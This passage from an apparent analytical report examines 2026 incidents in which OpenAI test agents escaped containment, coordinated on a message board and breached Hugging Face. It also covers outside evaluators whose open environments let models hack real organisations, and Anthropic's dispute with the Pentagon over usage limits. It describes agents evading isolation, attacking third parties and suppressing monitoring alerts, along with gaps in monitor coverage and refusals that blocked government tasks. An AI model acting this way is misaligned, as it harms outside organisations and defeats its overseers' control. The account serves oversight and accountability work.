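By then one internal team had known about the message board for over a month, and the on-call staff had known for more than a week. OpenAI writes that neither the board's existence nor the significance of the agents' communication was apparent to the leaders handling the July incident. If so, they lacked the fact that would have made the outage look like more than an ordinary security fault. Rebuilding the server erased the board as a side effect.

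Even without that fact, the responders knew two days before the restart that agents under test had taken control of an internal server. Whoever approved the restart could have waited. OpenAI does not say who that was or what the conditions for approval were, and again does not say whether anyone consulted the committee. Not For Private Gain also quotes an OpenAI employee saying "related incidents have been happening for a while", which makes it harder to see the July outage as a complete surprise.

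The repairs did not last, and according to the technical report, agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July (still the afternoon of 7 July in San Francisco). The time difference may explain why METR dates the start of the ExploitGym runs to 7 July in one place and 8 July in another. Otherwise the two accounts fit together well. OpenAI records the first message after the rebuild at 16:01 UTC on 8 July. METR puts the first message on the main board that evening, about five hours after agents set up another board that they used much less.

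### The attack and its discovery

Early on 11 July, agents began extracting confidential information from Hugging Face's servers. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. METR estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 took part in the attack. Many of them had impossible tasks, and METR thinks they were mainly looking for clues to how the test was scored. Activity fell sharply after many runs ended on 12 July, but METR could not determine why they ended. OpenAI does not claim that its staff intervened.

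Hugging Face noticed the attack first. It disclosed the attack on 16 July and said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but it did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's agents were still running at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when a security tool raised an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems. By 17:37, responders had begun to stop the ExploitGym runs. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service and warned Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack and had found the name of OpenAI's server in its own records. OpenAI announced its involvement on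 21 July.

OpenAI's own tools raised the alert on 19 July, so it might have made the connection even if Hugging Face had said nothing. Still, the match between the two companies' records is much better evidence than OpenAI's word alone, because Hugging Face kept its records independently.

On 19 July, responders began stopping runs about five and a half hours after the alert, and OpenAI does not mention any board approval. If the staff on call on 27 June had the same authority, they lacked only a reason to use it or a rule requiring them to. OpenAI has since said that it is building tools to find and halt evaluations across the company, so stopping them all in July was probably slow.

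The shutdown also depended on staff knowing where the model was running. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind the attack. On 29 July they shut down another version, which they had missed because it was little used. The company's inventory of where these models were deployed was therefore incomplete for up to six days during the emergency.

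### Monitors that were not running

Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI had emphasised the importance of monitoring AI systems inside the company well before the incident. One of its main methods is *chain-of-thought monitoring*, in which an automated system examines a model's actions and the reasoning it writes out as it works, and flags signs of cheating, deception or attempts to get round safeguards. Before July, OpenAI used these monitors on many of its largest training runs and on "a significant majority" of its internal use of coding agents. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that the monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident".

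These statements are consistent. A company can monitor 95% of its internal AI use and truthfully say it monitors nearly all of that use, even if the other 5% consists of hacking tests with the safeguards removed. An outsider who hears that a company monitors its internal models needs to ask which uses the company doesn't monitor.

OpenAI had a reason to remove its filters for ExploitGym, because a filter that blocks hacking would lower the score it was trying to measure. That reason doesn't apply to monitors, because a program that reads transcripts and alerts a person doesn't affect the score unless the person stops the run. OpenAI explains that its monitoring had historically concentrated on coding work and not on research, but does not say who decided to leave these evaluations out, or whether anyone did. If leaders believed that the monitoring covered dangerous tests, they had failed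 to turn their policy into a requirement for the team running those tests.

Tests of OpenAI's public products would not have revealed the problem either. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked surrounding systems during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, adding ChatGPT's usual system prompt and software could cut this tendency by a factor of more than 100. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved. An outsider who tested it as customers use it would have seen much better behavior than in OpenAI's evaluation, even with perfect proof of what was running on the public servers.

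OpenAI estimates that the monitors it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That would have been by early on 10 July, after the restart but before the worst of the damage. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it after using what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors' ability to catch this type of behaviour. A monitor in early July would have had to detect the behaviour without those improvements. Someone also has to act on an alert, and the responders did not act on the one of 27 June, although they understood much of what was happening.

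The new rules address this second weakness more directly. After one of the most severe alerts, responders have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the run to continue. The staff on 27 June had already confirmed that the activity was real, so this rule would have required them to pause the run if somebody had classed the alert as severe enough.

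OpenAI also now requires monitors on all training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. An outside assessor could check this fairly easily by searching the computing cluster's list of jobs for any that ran without a monitor. The assessor could check the 30-minute rule by staging a harmless violation without warning the responders and timing how long the run continued.

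The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that California's lawsuit cites OpenAI's October 2026 disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. In addition to checking coverage, an assessor would therefore need to confirm that the monitors kept running and that their alerts reached a person.

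### Whether the committee knew

OpenAI says that its response teams reported regularly to executive leadership once they understood the scale of the incident. It also says that the investigation and repairs went through its usual safety governance, which includes the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that advises OpenAI's leaders. So the committee was involved at some point after 20 July. OpenAI has published nothing showing whether the committee knew of the message board in May, the advice of 27 June or the restart.

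Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's first announcement, in July, described one of the two models as a more capable pre-release model. In August, OpenAI called the model that did most of the damage an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release. The difference may just reflect loose wording in July, but it matters for oversight because the committee's best-known power is to delay releases. The committee would eventually review a pre-release model, but might never review a research prototype.

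OpenAI's plan for handling future incidents only partly deals with this. In it, OpenAI promises severity levels that trigger escalation, a list of teams that must respond, and clear authority to pause work or approve a restart. In the published outline, OpenAI does not say how severe an incident must be before staff have to tell the committee. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to disclose how it kept the committee informed of earlier incidents, and suggests including this in the annual public report on OpenAI's mission that the agreements require. As of September, OpenAI had not published the first of these reports.

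Disobedience has the least support in the public evidence of the three ways a promise can fail. OpenAI has not described any instruction that the responders broke by letting the run continue. Its later promise of clearer rules on who can stop or restart a run suggests that the old rules were unclear. The staff seem to have lacked information and instructions more than willingness. But leaders were responsible for providing those instructions, and they may have failed to do so because they had not thought about it or because, as California's attorney general alleges, they put speed first.

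### California's lawsuit

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. His office had negotiated the restructuring agreements with the company a year earlier, but the claims reported in the press rest on general state law. The complaint's allegations are untested.

Bonta alleges, among other claims, that OpenAI deceived the public by giving assurances that it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped from the test environment, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He brings this claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair and fraudulent business practices. Courts applying that law require proof that a company's statements were likely to mislead the public, but not that the company meant to deceive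 anyone. The state could therefore win on this claim even if OpenAI's leaders believed their promise but their teams were not keeping it.

Bonta also claims that OpenAI's testing is a *public nuisance*, which in California means a harm or danger that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. The known victims of the July attack were a few companies, so the state will probably have to rely on the wider risk. It argues that OpenAI's conduct could endanger critical infrastructure and the public. It also argues that the attack was foreseeable, because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and chose to test them without proper oversight in an environment with exploitable flaws. OpenAI could answer that the agents exploited previously unknown weaknesses. The advice of 27 June and the restart of 7 July weaken that answer, since by then OpenAI knew that its agents were bypassing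 some of the controls.

Bonta called the attack "one of 80 known incidents". That number is hard to judge without a list. An agent opening a forbidden web page could count as one incident, and so could an agent stealing another company's credentials, which is far more serious.

The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them. The Unfair Competition Law also allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court treated each of the 80 alleged incidents as a single violation, the maximum would be $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court counted every person the company misled. Otherwise, an order about how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties.

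The two sides also disagree about how open OpenAI has been. Bonta's office served an investigative subpoena in September and says OpenAI has not answered its "detailed questions" about security incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. In the complaint, Bonta says the full extent of the violations is unknown because OpenAI has not been transparent. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand what went wrong and had worked constructively with Bonta's office to share information. He pointed to the technical and independent reports and said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI company had identified.

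Other states have asked for information too. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a demand by 15 states and repeats their statement that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July. OpenAI says the research model was for internal use only. If OpenAI is right, the states began their inquiry with a mistaken idea of where the model was running.

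Even if OpenAI has been transparent about the incident, as Pusateri says, it may not have answered the state's questions. Its technical report gives the time of many of the agents' actions to the minute, but much less detail about who at the company made each decision. If the lawsuit reaches discovery, the state could ask for any written record of what the internal team saw in late May, the on-call staff's advice of 27 June, the approval for the restart, and everything that OpenAI sent to the Safety and Security Committee before 20 July.

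## Safety tests run by hired evaluators

AI developers often hire outside firms to test how well an unreleased model can attack computer systems. The developer is still responsible for the model during such a test, but the outside firm builds and runs the test environment. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each disclosed that a model had broken into real organisations' systems during a test meant to involve only simulated ones. Irregular ran all of these tests. It is a Tel Aviv company with roughly 45 employees, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*. OpenAI also disclosed a problem in a test by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body rather than a contractor.

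### The disclosures

The earliest and most detailed account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July. In six runs, Claude models entered the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but Irregular's machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic had chosen to run the models without the filters and monitoring that protect its public products, to measure the models' full ability. The earliest breach happened in April, and Anthropic found all of them on 23 and 24 July by reviewing its own logs. The two organisations it reached had not noticed anything.

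OpenAI (2026) disclosed two cases on 4 August. In one, an error had left Irregular's environment open to the internet, and a model broke into a real website that shared its name with the fictional target. Irregular told OpenAI about this on 29 July. OpenAI says the model ran with reduced safeguards but doesn't say who decided that. It also doesn't date the runs, so outsiders can't tell how long the breach went unnoticed.

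In OpenAI's other case, AISI deliberately gave the models internet access, so that they could fetch tools as a human attacker would, and switched off their cyber filters. The test began on 25 July. AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and its staff contained the activity within about an hour, but they did not tell OpenAI until 3 August. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 attempts, according to its report, quoted by Willison (2026) in *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*. Two of the actions involved an OpenAI model. Some targeted real people and organisations, but AISI says these failed and that it knows of no harm.

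Meta said less. On 5 August it confirmed that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access and that the model had hacked another company (Reuters, 2026). *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) cites an unnamed source who said the model also changed that company's internal systems. Irregular told Meta about the breach, and Meta promised a full report, according to *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (Globes). Press accounts of Meta's statement give no date for the test and don't mention safeguards.

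Google's case became public last, seven weeks after Anthropic's, as Constantin (2026) points out in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*. Google's Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies in May. Irregular says it told all the affected developers in late July, at least eight weeks after the breaches. According to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, Google confirmed the breaches on 18 September, after a report in The Wall Street Journal, and said it had notified the authorities. The press accounts don't say whether anyone had lowered Gemini's safeguards.

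ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) gives Google's reason for not disclosing the hacks. Gemini had stopped by itself in each case before doing further damage, so Google considered that its safety checks had worked. The model's restraint is good news, but the test environment had still failed to contain it, and outsiders learned nothing about this from Google until a newspaper asked.

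The disclosures list a total of eight organisations breached in Irregular's tests, though the real number may be lower. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that different customers' models targeted the same real domain, so one victim may appear in several disclosures. The number could also be higher, because in one of Anthropic's incidents code from the model ran on 15 real systems, and Anthropic describes the owner of only one.

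### How one log review exposed all four cases

For about three months, neither Irregular nor its customers noticed the open connection. Then, on 21 July, OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, which prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 27 July, Anthropic told Irregular what it had found, and Irregular informed OpenAI two days later. Because four rival companies shared an evaluator, one mistake affected all of them, but Anthropic's discovery also reached the others within days.

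The public found out more slowly. Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Irregular declined on 7 August to say whether the problem had affected any other clients. Irregular later said that it had already told every affected developer by then, including Google. In a post later that month, Irregular wrote that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", although Google had not yet commented. A duty of confidentiality might explain this. Even so, anyone relying on Irregular's statements in August would have counted three affected developers when there were four.

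The breaches were also too rare for random sampling to catch easily. Anthropic searched 141,006 runs to find the six bad ones. A reviewer who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of catching at least one of the six, and would have needed to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance. Before the incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

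But reading transcripts is an inefficient way to find this kind of fault. The connection was open in every run that used the faulty setup, including runs where the model never tried to use it. Testing the connection directly could have revealed the problem on any day since April.

### Four missing checks

The developer in these cases promised containment, and the contractor set the network boundary. Anthropic could reasonably expect a specialist firm to have isolated its own test environment. Irregular runs some tests with internet access on purpose because real attackers have it. Its engineers may have assumed that the customer had approved the settings for this test.

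Sharing a check between two firms can make it less reliable. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careful check misses an open connection 10% of the time. If both firms always check, and do so independently, they will both miss it only 1% of the time. But suppose each firm skips the check half the time because it expects the other to do it. Each then misses the connection with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, and the chance that both miss it is

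0.55² ≈ 0.30.

A single firm that knew the job was its own would do three times better.

Something like this may have happened at Anthropic. In early April it began a company-wide effort to harden its defences, which brought in about 150 product engineers. The effort led Anthropic to block outbound traffic from its own computing clusters by default. The first breach from Irregular's machines happened that month. Anthropic later wrote that the effort had missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all".

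The first thing missing was a written agreement on internet access. Anthropic blames a "misunderstanding" with Irregular in one passage and a "misconfiguration" in another. The first would mean that the firms disagreed about what the setting should be, and the second that they agreed but somebody set it wrong. In November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, described a misconfiguration. He said that nobody had configured the isolation controls for the tests and that Irregular fixed the problem the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). Yet in its own post, Irregular promises clearer documentation of each test's setup "to prevent future misunderstandings". Neither firm's account mentions a written agreement on internet access.

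The developer should write down what the model is allowed to access, and the contractor should confirm in writing that its environment enforces those limits. Anthropic's prompt was no substitute for this, because it was addressed to Claude rather than to Irregular's engineers, and it gave Claude false information. In the AISI test, the prompt named systems that were out of bounds but did not explain how the agents could use the open internet.

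The two firms also needed to test the isolation together before the run. The contractor would have tried to reach a harmless outside address from each machine while the developer watched, and the run would have started only if every attempt failed. This would have caught the fault, whichever kind it was. Anthropic acknowledges that checking all the internet paths beforehand would have helped. Irregular usually has only 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, but the test can be automated and takes minutes.

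Once the run started, both firms should have been able to see live logs. Irregular argues that the logs are hard to monitor because the model's assigned work already looks like an attack, and ordinary security tools flag most of it. This argument is fair for transcripts but much weaker for records of network connections. In a sealed environment, any connection to an outside address other than the model's own service is a violation, whatever the model was trying to do. AISI noticed its problem in three days by watching data transfers, though it had more reason to watch because it knew its environment was open.

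It isn't clear whether anybody kept such a record at Irregular. In August, US Congressman Greg Casar asked Anthropic whether the evaluation environments' network logs were collected and who was responsible for reviewing them. Casar (2026) complained in a second letter, dated 2 September, that Anthropic had not answered.

Finally, someone needed to be responsible for stopping a run. Stopping was easy, and Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. A contractor's machines reach the model through the developer's service, so the developer can end any test without the contractor's permission by cutting that connection. But in their accounts, neither firm names a person or role at either company with the duty to watch these runs and halt them.

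### Irregular's account

Irregular admits it made mistakes. It says its engineers normally check that a fictional company's name isn't already in use, but missed a little-known real domain. It also says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps in. Lahav told The Indian Express that the models made the error worse by acting in powerful and unexpected ways. But Irregular concedes that better use of existing safeguards could have prevented most such incidents, so the models' abilities are a weak excuse.

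Irregular's claim that the issue came from "a single evaluation scenario" is harder to accept, because Anthropic says its three incidents each involved a different scenario. If Anthropic is right, the open connection was not confined to one scenario, and switching off one evaluation would not have fixed it. Irregular says it has resolved every issue, but also that its audit is still going on.

Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, made a related objection in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. He said that a shared cause does not turn several incidents into one. He also criticised the post because it gave no dates, did not name who was responsible for the repairs and set no criteria for checking them. "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader," he said. By contrast, AISI published how many incidents occurred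 in its own test and when it detected them, and committed to an independent review.

### What changed, and who has checked

Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models, then set rules for every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, the test environment may connect only to the model's own service, and the evaluator must verify this before each evaluation. The evaluator must also monitor the run live and end it if the model leaves the agreed scope. The prompt must now forbid the model from using the internet, whereas previously it only stated that there was no internet access. These rules fill most of the earlier gaps, but they rely on the evaluator to check isolation and don't require the developer to monitor the run.

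Anthropic says it has resumed external evaluations with these practices in place. It asked its partners to commit to them, which adds a layer of promises below its own, but it does not explain how it will find out if a partner breaks one.

OpenAI said in August that it would review how it approves internet access and lowered safeguards in outside tests, and how it sets stop conditions. Irregular disabled the affected evaluation, set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment, and promised a white paper on good practice without giving a date. Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that Heather Adkins, Google's head of security engineering, said Google had worked with its partner on changes to the testing process.

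In these statements, no company cites an outside check that the changes are working. At the end of August, Anthropic was still planning an independent review by METR. In July it had mentioned giving METR access to all the transcripts, which would let METR check the account of what happened. To confirm the repairs, METR would also need access to Irregular's environment.

Anthropic also says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the attacks. Casar objects that nobody outside the company can evaluate this claim while Anthropic withholds the logs.

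*AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary in the security trade publication SC Media, proposes that testing contracts require evaluators to keep a record of every run's configuration. If someone discovered a fault months later, each customer could ask whether its own runs had used the faulty setup, and no one would have to publish sensitive transcripts. Google, Meta and OpenAI could have asked Irregular this in July and compared the answer with their own logs.

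## Claude in the Pentagon: the developer's limits and the government's order to stop

Anthropic could have ended any of Irregular's tests by cutting off access to Claude. It could not cut off the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, because the military ran its own copies of Claude on classified networks. Anthropic's terms barred using those copies for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal weapons that operate without human control. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop these limits, the government ordered the department to stop using Claude within six months. In October the department declared that it had stopped. Military users and contractors decided whether to follow the limits and how quickly to carry out the order.

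### What Anthropic could see

Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. In February 2026 Claude was the only AI model on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to CBS News' *What's behind the Anthropic-Pentagon feud*. It got there through Palantir, a data analytics company that operates the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence. Officials used Maven to feed satellite images and drone footage to Claude and other models for tasks such as identifying possible targets, according to a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline. Anthropic supplied the model, Palantir built it into a product, and analysts and officers chose what to ask it.

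The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what Anthropic could see. In it, Judge Rita Lin decided one of Anthropic's two lawsuits against the government. Much of her description comes from a declaration by Anthropic's head of public sector. He works for an interested party, but the government had strong reason to contest his account and did not rebut it.

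The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to behave well, runs safeguards that can detect and sometimes block harmful activity, and makes customers agree to a usage policy. Claude Gov kept the training but lost most of the safeguards. A monitor gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block anything. The usage policy is "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts or their risk scores, and it cannot alter or shut down a model it has delivered. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company told a federal appeals court in Washington that it had no "kill switch".

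In principal–agent terms, nearly everything the military did with Claude was hidden action. If an analyst had used Claude to track thousands of Americans, the prompts and risk scores would have stayed with the government, and Anthropic would have found out only if somebody told it. Anthropic could then have ended the contract or withheld the next model, but the copy it had already delivered would have kept working.

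The January 2026 operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, then Venezuela's president, reportedly set off the dispute. After reports that the military had used Claude in it, an Anthropic spokesperson told CBS News that the company had not talked to the department about using Claude in particular operations. This denial is easy to believe, but it covers only conversations with the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, told the court that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation during a conversation with a software vendor. Lin's order does not name the operation or describe the executive's concern. Amodei had assured the department that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation, but the department still gave the questioning as one of its reasons for calling Anthropic a security risk.

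Asking a vendor was one of the few ways Anthropic could learn what the military was doing with its model. A supplier whose question was held against it will probably ask fewer questions.

According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic*, the emails between Amodei and Michael, released in court at the end of June, are mostly an argument over whether a developer can forbid the military certain uses at all. Amodei wrote that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible in surveillance, and that Claude could not yet be relied on for lethal autonomous warfare. In the exchanges Lin describes, the two men traded drafts of what the contract should allow, but she mentions no proposal for checking whether users complied with it.

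Better access would have helped only up to a point. If an analyst asks Claude to match phone records with addresses, the prompt might look the same whether the request is part of a lawful search for one foreign spy or a programme covering millions of people. Likewise, a model that labels a vehicle in a photograph cannot detect whether a person will check the label before somebody fires a missile. Training can make Claude refuse a forbidden request that a user states openly, but it works less well when software has split the request into harmless-looking parts.

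If Anthropic promised never to agree to these uses, it kept its word despite government measures that it told the court could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. That makes it hard to argue that its leaders did not mean the promise. If the promise was that nobody would use Claude in these ways, Anthropic had no way to assure anyone that it was being kept. Lin's order contains no evidence that the military broke either limit, but Anthropic would probably not have known if the military had.

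### The Pentagon's case for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's generative AI platform. The department told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered every AI services contract to include similar wording. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two.

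The Pentagon's case rests partly on accountability. Military leaders answer to an elected president, and Congress and the courts set limits on what they may do. A supplier's chief executive is not accountable to the people those limits protect. A defence official told CBS News that legality is the Pentagon's responsibility as the end user. Amodei partly agreed, writing in February that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

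Michael also worried that forces might get used to a model and then be "prevented from using it" in an emergency. Pentagon officials gave the example of a ballistic missile heading for the United States. In a declaration to the court, Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. An officer would understandably not want to phone a supplier during an attack. *Pentagon notifies Anthropic it’s deemed firm a supply-chain risk* (Manson and Eastland, Bloomberg) quotes a defence official as saying that the military would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command".

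However, a limit that exists only in a contract cannot physically stop anyone. An officer facing a missile could use Claude and leave the legal dispute for later. The limit restrains only commanders who intend to honour the contract, so it burdens the Pentagon while giving everyone else little protection.

Michael's worry applies better to what Anthropic trains into the model. According to The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*, he objected to a company's policy preferences being "baked into the model". A trained refusal stays in the model wherever it is deployed, including on networks that Anthropic cannot see. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude, found that it refused some prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to solve the problem. The Pentagon and its cloud providers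 test every new Claude model before approving it, so they should catch common refusals, but they could miss one that appears only in a rare emergency.

Dropping the two limits would not have removed the need for verification. "All lawful uses" also commits the department to obeying the law, and government lawyers, inspectors, judges and members of Congress check whether it does. Some of them can get access to classified work that no supplier will ever have. But they can enforce only existing law, and Amodei complained that the law on surveillance was out of date.

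### What OpenAI kept under its agreement

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of the order against Anthropic. OpenAI published extracts from the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and claimed that it had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work. Its three "red lines" rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI also criticised other developers for relying mainly on usage policies, which is a fair description of Anthropic's position on classified networks.

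The model runs only in the cloud, and OpenAI does not install it on edge devices, such as a computer aboard a drone. OpenAI can check this term well because it knows whether it has handed over a copy of the model. The term does not make fully autonomous weapons impossible under the agreement, though OpenAI argues that it does because such weapons would require edge deployment. A weapon with a data link could send images to a cloud server and receive a target back, although jamming and delay make this a bad design. There was also some doubt about which cloud the military would use. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* noted that OpenAI was not yet on Amazon's cloud, which the government uses.

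OpenAI also keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the safeguards around the model. These include classifiers, programs that label suspicious requests or answers, and OpenAI can update them. OpenAI says this lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines. If the classifiers' results reach its staff, OpenAI has a source of evidence that Anthropic lacked, but it does not explain how results from a classified network would reach those staff.

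Even with the results in hand, finding violations would take a lot of work. Suppose, with invented figures, that military users send a million requests a day and ten of them cross a red line. The classifier catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else. Then

true alerts = 10 × 0.9 = 9,

false alerts = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000,

and the share of alerts that are real is 9 / 1,009, or about 0.9%. Somebody with a security clearance would have to read about a thousand alerts a day to find nine violations. A real surveillance programme might be easier to spot, since it would probably generate thousands of similar requests, and an analyst could look for the pattern.

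The number of cleared staff therefore matters, but OpenAI does not give it. OpenAI says that cleared engineers will help the government and that cleared safety and alignment researchers will be "in the loop", which could mean that the researchers read individual requests or that they advise on improvements every few months. Clearances also restrict what these employees can tell their own company. An engineer who saw a violation in a secret programme might not be allowed to describe it to executives who lack clearance. Someone would need both the clearance to hear the details and the authority to suspend the service, and OpenAI does not say whether it has such a person.

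Under the contract's wording, OpenAI has less to verify than the red lines suggest. The contract allows "all lawful purposes" and bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon directive it cites requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons. OpenAI says later changes in the law will not loosen the limits, because the contract refers to the rules as they exist today. The published extracts give the date of the weapons directive but contain no statement that today's rules will continue to apply.

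On 2 March OpenAI announced additional wording, which says the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance". The department accepted that this covers tracking people with personal data bought from companies, which a promise to obey the law alone might not have ruled out. But OpenAI would have to infer a user's intention from logs of what the user asked for. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement. OpenAI could check that much more easily by looking at who holds each account, though it might not notice if somebody in another unit passed results to the NSA.

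OpenAI says it can change its safeguards while the military is using the model, and can end the contract if the government breaches it. The Pentagon had accused Anthropic of having this sort of control over a live system, but Anthropic turned out not to have it. The government later told the California court that whether Anthropic had real-time access was not its "true concern". It seems to have cared more about what the contract permitted and whether it trusted the supplier.

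All this comes from OpenAI's own account. The Hugging Face incident is a reason to ask how much OpenAI's monitoring covers, because OpenAI had monitors then too, but they were not running on the tests that went wrong. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that some military users had tried ChatGPT inside Maven by September 2026, which puts Palantir's software between OpenAI and the user. OpenAI's description from February and March does not explain whether its classifiers would receive a whole task in such a product or only the fragments the product sends.

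### The order to stop

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept all lawful uses. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for those, like the Pentagon, that relied on it. About an hour later Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for suppliers linked to foreign adversaries. He said its services would continue for no more than six months. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day.

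Several civilian agencies acted quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. Homeland Security told its staff to set up firewall blocks. Their speed does not show that they were more obedient than the military, because an agency whose employees use Claude as a separate service may only need to block a web address to remove it.

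Hegseth's original announcement on 27 February set a six-month deadline, which fell on 27 August. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, which moved the deadline to 1 September. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) gives the deadline as 30 September. The declaration of 5 October therefore came 39 days after the first of these deadlines and five days after the last. The BBC found no explanation for the delay.

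The courts added to the uncertainty. The department had designated Anthropic under two laws, which different courts review. On 26 March Lin suspended the designation under the first law, along with Trump's order and Hegseth's announcement, but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers. In April the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation during what it called "an active military conflict", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. People in the department could therefore cite a ruling in favor of either keeping Claude or removing it.

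The final rulings also conflicted. On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public statements. It also held that the first law is aimed at adversaries who might sabotage a system, and that Anthropic had shown no sign of doing so. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under the second law. That law covers risks from "any person", and the majority decided that it can apply to a supplier with no hostile intent. *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon's Claude ban* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes the majority as writing that restrictions encoded in Claude had stopped it from doing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion". The majority also thought that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public advocacy, had prompted the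 ban. To uphold the designation, it did not need to find that Anthropic could access a model after delivering it.

Both rulings stand for now. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because three times since 2018 it has reversed similar rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

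### Reluctance and dependence

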